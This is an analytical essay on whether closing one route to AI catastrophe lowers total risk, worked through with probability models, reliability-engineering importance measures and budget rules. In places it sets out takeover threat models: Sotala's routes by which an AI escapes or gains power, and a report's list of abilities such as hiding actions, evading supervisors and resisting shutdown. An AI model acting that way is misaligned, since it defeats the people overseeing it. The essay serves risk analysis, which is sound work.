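# Correlated and substitutable routes to AI catastrophe: what closing one of them is worth

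## The claim that closing one route changes little

Some researchers think that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe, possibly even human extinction. Most of them worry about an AI system that acts against human interests, and some worry as much about people who would use such a system as a weapon. To make the danger concrete, they describe scenarios in which an attacker, human or AI, spreads an engineered disease, disables the computer networks that power and money depend on, or gains political control. Each distinct way of causing the catastrophe is a *route*.

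Arguments about these scenarios tend to run the same way. A critic who knows the subject shows that one scenario fails. The proponent replies that it was only an example, and that an attacker who cannot take that route will take another. If the proponent is right, critics who refute scenarios one at a time achieve little, as do governments that block them one at a time.

The dispute about nanotechnology is one example. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of AI, described a system that invents molecular nanotechnology and kills everyone with microscopic machines, which he called "diamondoid bacteria". He presented this as a lower bound on what a very capable system could do. In *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, titotal (2023), a computational physicist who simulates matter at that scale, examined how far research had got with the technique behind the scenario, which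 would build diamond-like structures by mechanically pushing reactive molecules into place. titotal judged the research fairly dead, though one reader knew of two or three private firms still working on it. Another reader objected that engineered bacteria could do the job without diamond, and another that the post hardly touched the real disagreement, which is about how capable the AI would be. titotal answered that the post dealt with "one specific method" and had never claimed to debunk AI risk as a whole.

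Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, worked with an engineer and a mathematician to test the hypothesis that no scenario makes AI conclusively an extinction threat. They examined three routes: nuclear war, pathogens and climate change. His article in Scientific American, *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), reports mixed results. Nuclear war would probably leave survivors, but pathogens were a plausible extinction threat. Ordinary climate change was not, although the deliberate release of far stronger greenhouse gases could be. The Existential Risk Observatory replied in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025) that Vermeer's team had given no reason why a future AI should keep to those three fields. It added that an AI need not kill everyone directly, because it could first take control, which is easier, and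 then have as much time as it needed. A reader of the reply asked for a concrete strategy that RAND had missed. That seems a fair request, since the existence of other routes is a factual claim that needs support.

Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares think the support need not be a list. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* contains an extinction story, which they say "isn't a prediction" in *Resources for Part II*, a page of the book's online supplement. They concede that each added detail makes a particular path less likely, but they think the outcome can be easier to foresee than the path because many paths lead to it. Another page of the supplement, *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, compares this with chess. People who play worse than the program Stockfish can't predict its moves but can predict that it will win.

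The chess comparison makes the reasoning clear but assumes a lot. A chess program that finds one plan blocked usually has other legal moves and needs no new resources to switch, while an attacker in the physical world may need materials or helpers for one route that are useless for the next. People also trust Stockfish to win because they have seen it win, and there is no record of earlier attempts by such an attacker.

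### Sotala's disjunctive scenarios

Kaj Sotala, a researcher on AI risk, tried to list the routes in his chapter "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk". *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a page on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains the distinction. In a disjunctive model, any one of several conditions is enough to cause the disaster, so the disaster is at least as probable as the most likely condition. A conjunctive model requires all the conditions together, which makes the disaster no more probable than the least likely one.

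Sotala thinks critics wrongly read AI scenarios as conjunctive. The introduction to his chapter, which a Polish magazine printed in translation as *Rozłączne scenariusze katastrofalnego ryzyka SI* (2024), describes people who reject one premise of a scenario and then dismiss the whole analysis. He thinks the right response is to set out the different ways a catastrophe could happen and check whether the case depends on premises that are easy to refute. In *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016), he had already argued that controlling AI systems requires dealing with all the pathways, so blocking one is not enough.

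Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, sorts the alternatives under five headings:

- **How much power the AI gains.** It may gain enough to dominate the world, or only enough to cause a catastrophe, which Sotala puts at ten million deaths or more.
- **How capable it must be before it turns on people.** The threshold may be very low if the AI expects a rival to move first.
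- **Where its capability comes from.** One AI may improve suddenly, many may do so together, or people may hand over power by degrees. An AI may also excel at a few "crucial capabilities", of which Sotala names biological warfare, cyberwarfare and social manipulation.
- **How it gets free.** It may escape. Its makers may release it for profit, for criminal ends, on principle, in desperation or out of misplaced confidence. Or it may stay confined on paper while everyone follows its advice.
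- **How many AIs there are.** There may be one or several.

The finest divisions in Sotala's table multiply to 324 combinations (2 × 9 × 9 × 2), excluding the second heading, which has no fixed options. Some of those combinations make little sense, and the rest share most of their parts, so they should not be counted as hundreds of separate chances of disaster. Sotala's chapter starts from a fault tree by Barrett and Baum, a diagram of the conditions that must hold before a system fails. At its top level, the tree requires both that the AI become powerful enough to cause the catastrophe and that its actions be unsafe. Nearly all of Sotala's alternatives concern the first condition. A measure that reliably prevented the second would therefore prevent the catastrophe, however many ways there are to meet the first.

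### The argument in five steps

Three definitions are necessary before the argument can be stated exactly. The *total risk* is the probability that the catastrophe happens by any route within a stated period. *Closing* a route means changing the world so that the route no longer works, and *refuting* a route means showing that it would not have worked anyway. Spelled out, the proponents' reply then goes like this:

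1. Several routes lead to the catastrophe.
2. The routes depend on one shared capability, such as the general competence of an AI system, so where that capability exists most of them are open.
3. An attacker who finds one route blocked can switch to another in time and at little cost.
4. So closing one route barely lowers the total risk.
5. So refuting one route should barely lower anyone's estimate of the total risk.

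Step (1) does not establish step (4) without step (2) or step (3). Suppose each route were open only in circumstances where the others were shut. There would still be several routes, but closing one would remove all the risk that ran through it.

Step (2) can support the conclusion even if no attacker changes plans, provided that there are several attackers. In one of Sotala's example scenarios, many half-capable AI systems attack to avoid being overtaken by one another, each using whatever methods it is good at. Blocking the one that relies on biology would not stop the others. Step (3) can support the conclusion with a single attacker, and even without a shared capability, if the attacker has time to acquire what the next route requires. In the scenarios that proponents usually describe, both steps apply, because the shared capability makes another route available and the attacker switches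 to it. But either step can fail without the other, and different evidence bears on each.

The evidence in these sources for step (2) is only suggestive. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report found current systems cannot cause humanity to lose control, and lists what AI would first have to get much better at: planning on its own over long periods, hiding its actions, evading its supervisors, getting into systems that act on the real world, and resisting shutdown. Axios also notes that some recent AI agents have acted autonomously and maliciously. Nearly all the abilities on that list would help an AI along any route. Vermeer's team approached the question as sceptics and arrived at a similar list. To cause extinction, an AI would need to have that objective, control key physical systems, win human help and stay hidden, and be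 able to carry on once people were gone.

The physical systems Vermeer has in mind differ between routes, though. For a nuclear attack he means the power to launch weapons, and for an attack on the climate he means chemical plants. An AI that met the first requirement might be far from meeting the second. A requirement specific to one route is a *bottleneck*. The more bottlenecks matter, the less we can infer from a shared capability about how many routes are open.

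In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) take a position between the two camps. They write that blocking an essential step can reduce the risk of its pathway, but that nobody should draw conclusions about overall risk before examining the alternative routes and shared vulnerabilities. Shared vulnerabilities are easy to overlook. Several routes can be open together because the attacker is capable, but also because the defences rely on the same institutions, communications or sources of information. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that safeguards that look separate may then fail at the same time, so their number matters less than what they depend on. They don't estimate how much any of this matters, and their formula for combining the pathways is a deliberate placeholder.

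Step (5) is a separate inference that someone could reject while accepting step (4). Refuting a route differs from closing one because it changes what people know rather than the world, and the new knowledge may bear on other routes or on the judgement of whoever proposed the first. Readers of titotal's post argued about this. One imagined a woman who repeatedly says that a ship will sink because its boilers will explode. When an engineer explains why the boilers are fine, she says that the ship will hit a sandbar instead. The reader said that she may still be right, but her listeners should trust the prediction somewhat less. Another reader objected that the theory had been sabotage all along, and that exploding boilers were only one way a saboteur might sink the ship.

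The first reader replied that if the believers in the saboteur named their ten clearest methods and all ten turned out to be impossible, that ought to lower anyone's estimate, so the failure of just one ought to lower it by some smaller amount. This is nearly right. If ten refutations together lower the estimate, at least one of them must lower it, but that one could be the tenth, which exhausts the list, and the first might have almost no effect.

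### Two meanings of a route's probability

Much of the confusion comes from using the phrase "the probability of the biological route" without specifying which event it refers to. A probability is a number from 0 to 1 for how likely an event is. A conditional probability is how likely an event is given that something else is true. Two events are independent if learning that one happened doesn't change the probability of the other.

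This example uses three routes, biological, cyber and political, and 1,000 equally likely possible futures. In 900 of them, none of the routes would work, most often because no AI system is capable enough. In the other 100, an attacker exists, at least one route would work for it, and the catastrophe happens, so the total risk is 10 percent. The numbers below are invented and cover only those 100 futures.

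| Route | Would work if tried | Is the route actually taken | Is the only route that would work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 80 | 50 | 10 |
| Cyber | 70 | 30 | 10 |
| Political | 60 | 20 | 5 |

The first column of numbers adds up to 210, more than twice the number of catastrophes, because several routes can be ones that "would work if tried" in the same future, and each such future then counts more than once. The routes are also correlated. The cyber route would work in 7 percent of all 1,000 futures. Suppose the biological and cyber routes would both work in 55 futures. Then, of the 80 futures where the biological route would work, the cyber route would also work in 55, or about 69 percent. Each route has a low probability of working across all futures because capable attackers are scarce, and both probabilities are higher in futures where such an attacker exists.

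The second column adds up to 100 because a catastrophe normally happens by one route. (If an attacker combines two, the combination can count as a route of its own.) These shares divide the total risk into 5 percentage points for the biological route, 3 for cyber and 2 for political. It doesn't follow that closing the biological route would save 5 points and cut the total risk in half.

If the attackers in those 50 futures give up when they find the biological route closed, the total risk falls from 10 percent to 5. But in 40 of the 50, another route would also have worked. If the attackers in those 40 switch to the cyber or political route in time, the total risk falls only to 9 percent. The closure therefore reduces the risk by either 5 percentage points or 1, depending on what the attackers do next, even though each route's share of the original risk is the same in both cases. With other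 invented numbers, the gap could be wider. If a second route had been open in all 50 futures, the closure would not have reduced the risk at all against attackers who switch freely, yet the biological route would still have accounted for half of the original total.

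## How the risks of several routes combine

Suppose for now that any attacker who finds one route closed switches to another that works, in time and without extra effort or expense. The catastrophe then happens whenever at least one route would work. This is the most favorable assumption for proponents of the view that closing one route achieves little, because a closure is worth more if some attackers give up. It also lets us calculate the risk with ordinary probability theory, without modeling the attackers' choices.

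### The probability that at least one route works

Under that assumption, the total risk is the probability of a *union*, the event that at least one of several things is true. For two routes, A and B, it is

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

where P(A) is the probability that route A would work. The first two terms count twice every future in which both routes work, and the third removes the extra count. With three routes, the correction needs a correction of its own:

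P(A or B or C) = P(A) + P(B) + P(C) − P(A and B) − P(A and C) − P(B and C) + P(A and B and C)

If all three routes work in some future, the single terms count that future three times and the pair terms subtract it three times, so the last term has to add it back once. This is the *inclusion-exclusion* method.

The inclusion-exclusion formula can be applied to the earlier example of 1,000 futures. The figures given there, including the 55 futures in which the biological and cyber routes would both work, imply that the biological and political routes would both work in 50 futures, the cyber and political routes in 40, and all three in 35. At least one route would therefore work in 80 + 70 + 60 − 55 − 50 − 40 + 35 = 100 futures, or 10 percent.

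That calculation needed seven numbers for three routes. Ten routes would need 1,023, and nobody has anything like that many estimates. Even without knowing the overlaps, though, we can put limits on the total risk. It can't be lower than the largest single risk, because any one route is enough to cause a catastrophe. It also can't be higher than the sum of the single risks, because that sum includes every future in which a route leads to catastrophe and may count some of them more than once. In the example, the limits are 8 and 21 percent.

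When the single risks are small, treating the routes as independent gives a total very close to the upper limit. The total risk from three routes at 1 percent each is between 1 and 3 percent, and it is 2.97 percent if they are independent. An analyst who assumes independence is therefore close to assuming the worst case, perhaps unintentionally.

The *marginal value* of a closure is the total risk before it minus the total risk after it. If closing route A leaves the other routes as they were, this comes to

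P(A or B or C) − P(B or C) = P(A works, and neither B nor C does)

Closing a route therefore prevents only the catastrophes in which no other route would work. In the example, only one route would work in 25 of the 100 catastrophes. In the other 75, at least two would work, so closing any one of them would not prevent the catastrophe, although closing several in succession might.

### One example worked four ways

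Suppose each of three routes, A, B and C, has a 10 percent chance of working. The chance that at least one works could then be anywhere from 10 to 30 percent, and closing route A could reduce it by anywhere from zero to 10 percentage points, depending on how the routes are related.

The routes might be *mutually exclusive*, meaning that no two work in the same future. This could happen if each route needed a different kind of AI system and developers built only one kind. The total risk is then the sum, 30 percent, and closing route A reduces it to 20 percent.

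If the three routes are independent and each has a 10 percent chance of leading to catastrophe, the chance that none of them does is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, so the total risk is 27.1 percent. Closing route A lowers the total risk to 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19 percent. This reduction of 8.1 percentage points equals route A's 10 percent multiplied by the 81 percent chance that neither of the other routes leads to catastrophe.

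Full overlap is the opposite extreme. In 10 percent of futures every route would lead to catastrophe, and in the rest none would. The total risk is 10 percent, and closing route A doesn't change it.

The proponents picture the routes differently. Suppose a sufficiently capable AI system appears in 20 percent of futures, and no route works without one. Where the system exists, each of the three routes has a 50 percent chance of working, independently of the others, because each has its own bottleneck that the system might not get past. Each route still has a 10 percent chance overall (0.2 × 0.5). The chance that at least one route works is 0.2 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 17.5 percent. Closing route A lowers this to 0.2 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.5), or 15 percent.

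| How the routes are related | Total risk | Total after closing route A | Points saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutually exclusive | 30% | 20% | 10 |
| Independent | 27.1% | 19% | 8.1 |
| Shared capability | 17.5% | 15% | 2.5 |
| Fully overlapping | 10% | 10% | 0 |

If all three routes stay open but the chance that the capability appears is halved, from 20 percent to 10, the total falls from 17.5 percent to 8.75. That reduction is three and a half times as large as the one from closing route A, but halving the chance may not be the better policy, because it could be far harder than closing one route. Closing route A lowers the total as much as cutting the capability's chance by a seventh, from 20 percent to about 17.1, so those two measures would be equally good if they took the same effort.

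### Why overlap cuts both ways

Down the table, the reduction in risk from closing one route falls from 10 percentage points to zero, as the proponents would expect. The total risk also falls, from 30 percent to 10 percent. If the risk of each single route stays fixed, overlap makes closing one worth less, but it also makes the catastrophe less likely than it would be if the routes were independent.

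It is therefore inconsistent to estimate a high total risk by treating the routes as independent and then call closing one useless because they overlap. Three independent routes at 10 percent each give a total of 27 percent, and closing one removes almost a third of that total. If the routes overlap enough to make the closure useless, the total is nearer 10 percent.

A high total and a nearly worthless closure can still go together, if the single-route risks are themselves high for a common reason. In the shared-capability model, write c for the probability that the capability appears, q for the probability that each route works once it has, and n for the number of routes. Then

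total risk = c × [1 − (1 − q)ⁿ]

value of closing one route = c × q × (1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹

With three routes, different values of c and q give very different results:

| Chance of the capability (c) | Chance each route then works (q) | Total risk | Points saved by closing one route | Share of the total saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 79.9% | 0.7 | 0.9% |
| 80% | 10% | 21.7% | 6.5 | 30% |
| 20% | 50% | 17.5% | 2.5 | 14% |
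| 5% | 90% | 5.0% | 0.05 | 0.9% |

In the top row, which is the world the proponents have in mind, the capability is likely, most routes work once it exists, and closing one of them achieves next to nothing. In the bottom row, closing a route removes the same small share of the risk, but the total risk is only 5 percent. The share doesn't depend on c, because c multiplies both formulas and cancels. A critic can therefore accept that closing one route achieves next to nothing and still think the catastrophe unlikely.

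In the second row, the AI is probably coming but finds each route hard. Closing one route then removes 30 percent of the risk, about the same share as if the routes were independent. Bottlenecks like those Vermeer's team described, such as control of weapons or chemical plants, are reasons to think q is low for some routes.

Adding routes makes closing any one of them worth less, but it raises the total risk only up to a limit. With c at 20 percent and q at 50 percent, going from three routes to ten reduces the value of closing one from 2.5 percentage points to 0.02, while the total risk rises from 17.5 percent to just under 20. Further routes could not push it past 20 percent, because no route works without the capability. A long list of routes can therefore show that closing one is futile without showing that the danger is large.

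The number of routes can produce a high total on its own only if the routes are independent and share no requirement. Thirty such routes at 10 percent each would give a total of about 96 percent, and closing one would lower it by only about half a percentage point. But independence contradicts the proponents' premise that the routes depend on one capability, and it would require thirty separate reasons for alarm. If they keep the premise, their case depends mainly on c and q, and adding more routes cannot make up for a low c.

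The model greatly simplifies, because capability comes in degrees and routes may share more than their dependence on the attacker's ability. If ten routes all need the same laboratory skill, they are not independent even once the capability exists, and removing that skill would close all ten.

### How engineers treat failures with a shared cause

Reliability engineers have worked on this problem for decades, usually from the defender's side. They install several pumps or alarms so that one can fail without harm, then worry about anything that might disable them all. Marvin Rausand's lecture slides on risk assessment, *Common Cause Failures*, define a *common-cause failure* as one in which two or more items fail within a specified time because of a single shared cause, making the system's success uncertain. The nuclear industry led the study of such failures. *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*,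 by Rausand and Lundteigen, dates the first guideline on modelling them to the American Reactor Safety Study of 1975.

Dung and Mai (2025) raise the same concern about AI safety in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. They imagine ten safety techniques that each fail with probability 0.1, in a system that stays safe as long as any one of them works. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together with probability one in ten billion. If they are perfectly correlated, the probability is 0.1, and nine of the techniques add no protection. Dung and Mai then check seven real safety techniques against seven conditions that could make them fail, and tentatively conclude that the techniques share many of these conditions, though with notable variation.

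Correlation raises the overall risk when all of several safeguards must fail for a disaster to occur, and lowers it when any one of several routes is enough to cause the disaster. The safety consultancy exida gives approximate formulas for both arrangements in a protective system with two channels. If either channel can act alone, protection is lost only when both fail. If the two channels must act together, protection is lost when either fails.

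Suppose a safety system has two channels, and each channel's failure rate multiplied by the time between tests is 0.02. In exida's formulas, moving a tenth of those failures to a shared cause raises the average failure probability about eightfold if either channel is enough for the system to work, from 0.013 percent to 0.11 percent. If the system needs both channels, the same change lowers the probability slightly, from 2 percent to 1.9 percent. Routes to catastrophe behave like the channels in the system that needs both, because one route is enough to cause a catastrophe.

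The tenth in that calculation is what engineers call *beta*, and the *beta-factor model* is their simplest way of handling shared causes. Lecture notes from NTNU, the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, set it out. If a component fails at rate λ, a fraction β of that rate comes from a cause that disables every component at once, and the rest comes from causes peculiar to the component:

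shared rate = β × λ

individual rate = (1 − β) × λ

The notes then treat the shared cause as an extra, "virtual" component, which can bring down the system by itself.

This applies to routes if "the route opens" replaces "the component fails". Each of the three routes has a 90 percent chance of staying shut. One shared cause and three individual ones could open a route, and their rates add up to β + 3(1 − β) = 3 − 2β times the rate for one route. The total risk is therefore 1 − 0.9^(3−2β), and after route A is closed it is 1 − 0.9^(2−β). If the routes are independent (β = 0), closing route A lowers the total risk from 27.1 to 19 percent. If they overlap fully (β = 1), the risk stays at 10 percent. With β at one half, it falls from 19 to 14.6 percent.

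The beta-factor model is an awkward fit for AI because its shared cause opens every route at once, and each route can also open without it. A capability, as proponents describe it, is necessary for every route but not sufficient for any. The binomial failure rate model, another standard tool in the field, fits better. In it, a shock arrives and each component then fails with some fixed probability, just as each route works with probability q once the capability exists.

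Anyone using these models has to decide which items belong together. The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, describes a common-cause group as components that analysts consider likely to fail together, usually because they are similar in purpose, manufacturer, maintenance or surroundings. It also warns that modelling uncertainties can lead analysts to overestimate the potential for joint failure. Proponents of the shared-capability argument likewise need to say what the routes have in common and how much of each route's difficulty this common factor removes.

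### Measuring the importance of one route

Engineers also need to know which component to improve first, and they have several *importance measures* for this. Vesely, Davis and colleagues (1983), in *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications*, written for the NRC, defined two. *Risk reduction worth* helps to rank improvements by how much they could lower the risk. *Risk achievement worth* helps to identify the existing features that most need to stay reliable. A decision about closing a route calls for risk reduction worth, which in its usual form is a ratio:

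risk reduction worth of A = total risk ÷ total risk with A closed

A value of 1 means closing the route has no effect. For route A, the value is 1.5 if the routes are mutually exclusive, 1.43 if they are independent, 1.17 if they share a capability, and 1 if they overlap fully.

An older measure is *Birnbaum importance*, which the statistician Zygmund William Birnbaum proposed in 1969. It is the rate at which the total risk changes as the probability of one component's failure changes. As Rausand, in *Component Importance*, explains, this equals a simple difference:

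Birnbaum importance of A = total risk if A is sure to work − total risk if A is sure not to work

With independent routes, the total is 100 percent if route A is sure to work and 19 percent if it is sure not to, so route A's importance is 0.81. This is also the probability that route A is decisive, meaning that neither of the others works. Multiplying it by route A's probability, 0.1, gives the marginal value of the closure, 8.1 points. Rausand calls this product the *improvement potential*. Because the total is linear in each route's probability, a half-effective closure that cuts route A from 10 percent to 5 would reduce the total by half as much, about 4 points.

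Rausand warns that the rate-of-change definition can't be used when components depend on one another, and the shared-capability case shows why. Closing route A in that case reduces the total risk by 2.5 percentage points. Route A works in 10 percent of futures, and in those futures the capability is present, so the chance that B and C both fail is only 25 percent. Multiplying the 10 percent by 85 percent, the overall probability that neither B nor C works, would overstate the reduction as 8.5 points.

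For dependent components, engineers sometimes use the difference between the two totals instead, but this also needs care. Among futures in which route A happens not to work, the total risk is only 8.3 percent, because many of those futures lack the capability altogether. Closing route A does not make the capability less likely, so the risk that remains after a closure is higher, at 15 percent.

The remedy is to give the shared cause a place of its own, as the NTNU notes do with their virtual component. The capability becomes one component, with probability 20 percent, and each route's bottleneck becomes another, which the attacker gets past with probability 50 percent. These four components are independent, so Birnbaum's measure applies again:

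| Component | Probability | Birnbaum importance | Points saved by removing it | Risk reduction worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting past route A's bottleneck | 50% | 0.05 | 2.5 | 1.17 |
| The shared capability | 20% | 0.875 | 17.5 | Undefined, since no risk remains |

The importance of route A's bottleneck is the probability that the capability exists and both other routes fail, which is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05. The importance of the capability is the probability that at least one route would work if it existed, which is 0.875. Halving the capability's probability lowers it by 10 points, which lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.875 × 10 = 8.75 points, the same answer as before.

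Another measure, *Fussell-Vesely importance*, can mislead badly when routes overlap. Nuclear analysts commonly use it, and here it amounts to the probability that a route would work, given that the catastrophe happens. When routes overlap fully, each gets the highest possible score because every route works in every catastrophe, yet closing only one would not reduce the risk. Anyone who argues that a route deserves priority because it turns up in nearly every scenario is using this measure informally, and it is the wrong measure for setting priorities.

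The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), which advises the NRC, prefers to judge a decision by its effect on total risk where analysts can calculate it. ACRS's *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000) also lists limitations of importance measures, including that each member of a group may look insignificant even though the group matters. The fully overlapping routes are the extreme case, because closing any one of them leaves the risk unchanged, while closing all three removes the entire 10 percent.

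ACRS also points out that an incomplete risk assessment distorts the measures. The most likely omission here is a route that nobody has thought of. If the shared-capability example had a fourth route, as likely to work as the others, the value of closing route A would halve from 2.5 percentage points to 1.25, while the total risk would rise only from 17.5 percent to 18.75 percent. An analyst who missed the fourth route would slightly underestimate the total risk but overestimate the value of closing route A by a factor of two.

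## How the value of a closure depends on the other routes and on time

An overlooked fourth route would halve the value of closing route A. Closing one of the other routes has the opposite effect and raises it, so the value of each closure depends on which others people make. The shared-capability model shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the capability has a 20 percent chance of appearing, and each of three routes then works 90 percent of the time. Closing them one after another gives these results:

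| Routes closed | Total risk | Points saved by the latest closure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.98% | |
| One | 19.8% | 0.18 |
| Two | 18% | 1.8 |
| Three | 0% | 18 |

Closing a route prevents a catastrophe only if every other open route fails, and once the capability exists, each route fails only 10 percent of the time. Each closure is therefore worth ten times as much as the one before it, so closing the last of the three routes is worth a hundred times as much as closing the first, even though the routes are identical.

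### Starting a series of closures

Closing all three routes lowers the risk by the full 19.98 percentage points, and this can't be done without the first closure. The first closure alone lowers the risk by less than a fifth of a point, which is a good reason not to stop there but not a reason to reject the whole programme.

Suppose each closure costs $1 billion, and an unrelated project would save 3 points for every billion spent on it. With $1 billion, the unrelated project is far better. With $2 billion it is still better, saving 6 points compared with 1.98 for two closures. With $3 billion, the three closures would save 19.98 points and the unrelated project only 9. An official who approves $1 billion at a time, and always picks whatever saves most, will therefore never close a route, even with $3 billion to spend in total.

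Nobody who closes the first route can be certain that the others will be closed too, but even a small chance of this can make the first closure worth much more. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that other people will close both remaining routes, and otherwise they will close neither. The first closure then has a 90 percent chance of being worth 0.18 points and a 10 percent chance of being worth 18, for an average of almost 2 points. That is about eleven times its value if the other routes are sure to stay open.

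The proponents can reply with the serious objection that nobody will ever close every route, because nobody can list them all. If there is a fourth route that works as often as the others, closing the three known ones only lowers the total risk from just under 20 percent to 18, so a programme that seemed to cut the risk by 20 points cuts it by about 2. The case for closing routes one by one is therefore much stronger where the routes have been few and well understood for a long time than where people keep discovering new ones.

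### Marginal and average credit

The three routes are identical, but the credit for closing one ranges from 0.18 points to 18, depending on the order of the closures. The *Shapley value* gives the three closures equal credit by averaging what each adds across every possible order. Each route is closed first in a third of the orders, second in a third and last in a third, so the credit for closing it is (0.18 + 1.8 + 18) ÷ 3 = 6.66 points.

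Average credits always add up to the effect of the whole programme, so they are useful for dividing praise or costs among the agencies that carried it out. They are a poor guide to what to do next. An agency that closed one route expecting 6.66 points would get 0.18. If it had already closed two, it might use the same figure to reject a third closure that was well worth its price for 18 points but not for 6.66.

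The two kinds of credit differ this much only because the routes overlap heavily. If three independent routes each carry a 10 percent risk, closing them one after another lowers the total risk by 8.1, 9 and 10 percentage points, an average of about 9. The order of closure then hardly matters, and neither does the choice between marginal and average credit.

### Dividing a budget

Often a defender can't close a route completely but can make it less likely to work. Suppose the defender has enough resources to take 90 percentage points off one route's chance of working once the capability exists, or 30 points off each of the three. Closing one route lowers total risk by 0.18 points, as before. Spreading the effort leaves each route with a 60 percent chance of working, so the probability that all three fail together is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4 percent, up from 0.1 percent. Total risk then falls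 by 1.26 points to 18.72 percent, which is seven times the reduction from closing one route.

The even split wins because the chance of surviving several independent dangers is a product, and a product stays low while any of its factors is low. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, worked out the best way to divide a budget in this situation. They assume that money spent on a danger raises the chance of surviving it in proportion to the amount spent. What matters for each danger is then

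ratio = baseline chance of survival ÷ addressability

where addressability is how much the whole budget would raise that chance. Money should go first to the danger with the lowest ratio. Spending raises the ratio, and once it reaches that of the next danger, the two should share what is left.

Their example has two catastrophes, with survival chances of 4 and 40 percent. Raising the first chance from 4 to 9 percent does more good than raising the second from 40 to 80. The chance of surviving both starts at 1.6 percent, and it rises to 3.6 percent with the first improvement but only to 3.2 percent with the second. The first improvement multiplies the chance of surviving both by 2.25, while the second doubles it. This surprises people because a gain of 5 percentage points seems much smaller than a gain of 40.

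If each of those improvements would use up the whole budget, the ratios are 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8 and 40 ÷ 40 = 1. Under the rule, 60 percent of the money then goes to the first danger and 40 percent to the second. The survival chances become 7 and 56 percent, and the chance of surviving both is 3.92 percent, which is higher than if all the money went to either danger alone.

Elga and colleagues also tested whether people allocate money this way. In their first experiment, 783 Americans recruited online imagined running an organization that works to reduce existential risk. Each participant divided a hypothetical $100 million among three independent dangers in each of six problems, drawn from a set of 120. Participants correctly gave more to dangers that money could reduce more effectively. But they gave too little to the dangers that people were least likely to survive, and they generally spread the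 budget too evenly.

One possible explanation is that the ratio is hard to work out. A second experiment therefore presented the same problems in two other ways. One group of 797 people saw the money's effect as an increase in the chance of avoiding each disaster. Another group of 492 also saw the number by which the full budget would multiply that chance. Neither group did better. The extra number seems to have confused people, since 59 percent of those who saw it failed a check on whether they were following the task, compared with about a third of the others. The results above exclude anyone who failed.

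The participants were members of the public, and Elga and colleagues want the experiment repeated with policymakers. They suggest showing decision-makers complete budgets, each labelled with its effect on the overall risk, instead of asking them to compare projects one at a time. That would also help the official who kept turning down single closures, because the list would include a budget that closed all three routes, labelled with its effect of 19.98 points.

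### Whether this matters when the risks are small

When Elga summarized the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader named Vasco objected that its example was unrealistically bleak. The chances of surviving the three dangers in the example were 2, 9 and 43 percent, so the chance of surviving all three was below 0.1 percent. Vasco argued that if every risk is 10 percent or less, the reductions can be added up, and the money should go wherever it removes the most risk per dollar.

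Elga largely agreed. He compared two dangers, one that people have a 90 percent chance of surviving and one with a 99 percent chance. A small improvement to the first chance raises overall survival by 10 percent more than the same improvement to the second. If the chance of surviving the first danger is 80 percent, the advantage is about 24 percent. These differences are modest, and uncertainty about what the money would achieve could easily be larger.

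Elga also pointed out that the philosopher Toby Ord makes the same concession in Appendix D of his book *The Precipice* (2020), noting that the effect matters little when all the risks are close to zero. Elsewhere in the book, Ord proposes a simpler rule for when the risks are equally tractable, or nobody knows which is more tractable: the world should spend on each in proportion to its contribution to the total risk. *A critique of the precipice* quotes this rule and objects that Ord hardly tries to estimate how tractable each risk is. In Elga's terms, that leaves out addressability, one of the two quantities in the ratio.

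The two rules can lead to very different budgets. When risks are small and returns are steady, Elga's rule puts nearly all the money where each dollar removes the most risk. Proportional spending makes sense if returns diminish, for example if each doubling of the money spent on a risk removes the same fraction of it. Diminishing returns are probably more realistic, and Elga and colleagues accept that their assumption of steady returns is usually unrealistic.

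Vasco's argument also relies on the risks being independent, as they are in the paper. Routes that share a capability can each carry a small risk and still overlap almost completely. In the earlier case of a capability with a 5 percent chance of appearing and three routes that then work 90 percent of the time, each route has an overall risk of 4.5 percent, well under Vasco's limit. Adding the risks gives a total of 13.5 percent and an estimated saving of 4.5 points from closing one route. The true total is just under 5 percent, and closing one route saves 0.045 points, a hundredth of the estimate. In a case like this, the planner should ask how likely people are to survive each route once the capability exists. Elga's result matters when that chance is low, and here it is 10 percent.

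Overlap also makes Ord's phrase "contribution to total risk" ambiguous. In the example at the start of this section, a route's contribution could be 0.18, 6.66 or 18 points. Since the routes are identical, they get equal shares of the money on any of these measures. But the choice of measure determines how much they get in total when they compete for funds with an unrelated danger.

### What a closure is worth in time

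The calculations so far concern whether the catastrophe happens within a fixed period. Over a long enough period, a closure may postpone the catastrophe by years without preventing it.

Suppose three independent routes each lead to catastrophe at a steady rate of 1 percent a year. Their combined rate is 3 percent a year, so the chance of a catastrophe within 50 years is 1 − e^(−0.03 × 50), or about 78 percent. Closing one route cuts the combined rate to 2 percent and the 50-year risk to about 63 percent. The average wait for a catastrophe, which is 1 divided by the rate, increases from about 33 years to 50.

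The saving in total risk depends heavily on the period:

| Period | Total risk | After closing one route | Points saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 25.9% | 18.1% | 7.8 |
| 50 years | 77.7% | 63.2% | 14.5 |
| 200 years | 99.8% | 98.2% | 1.6 |

Someone could make the closure look useless by choosing a period of 200 years, or valuable by choosing 50. The increase in the average wait doesn't depend on the period chosen. The first closure adds about 17 years, and a second would add another 50.

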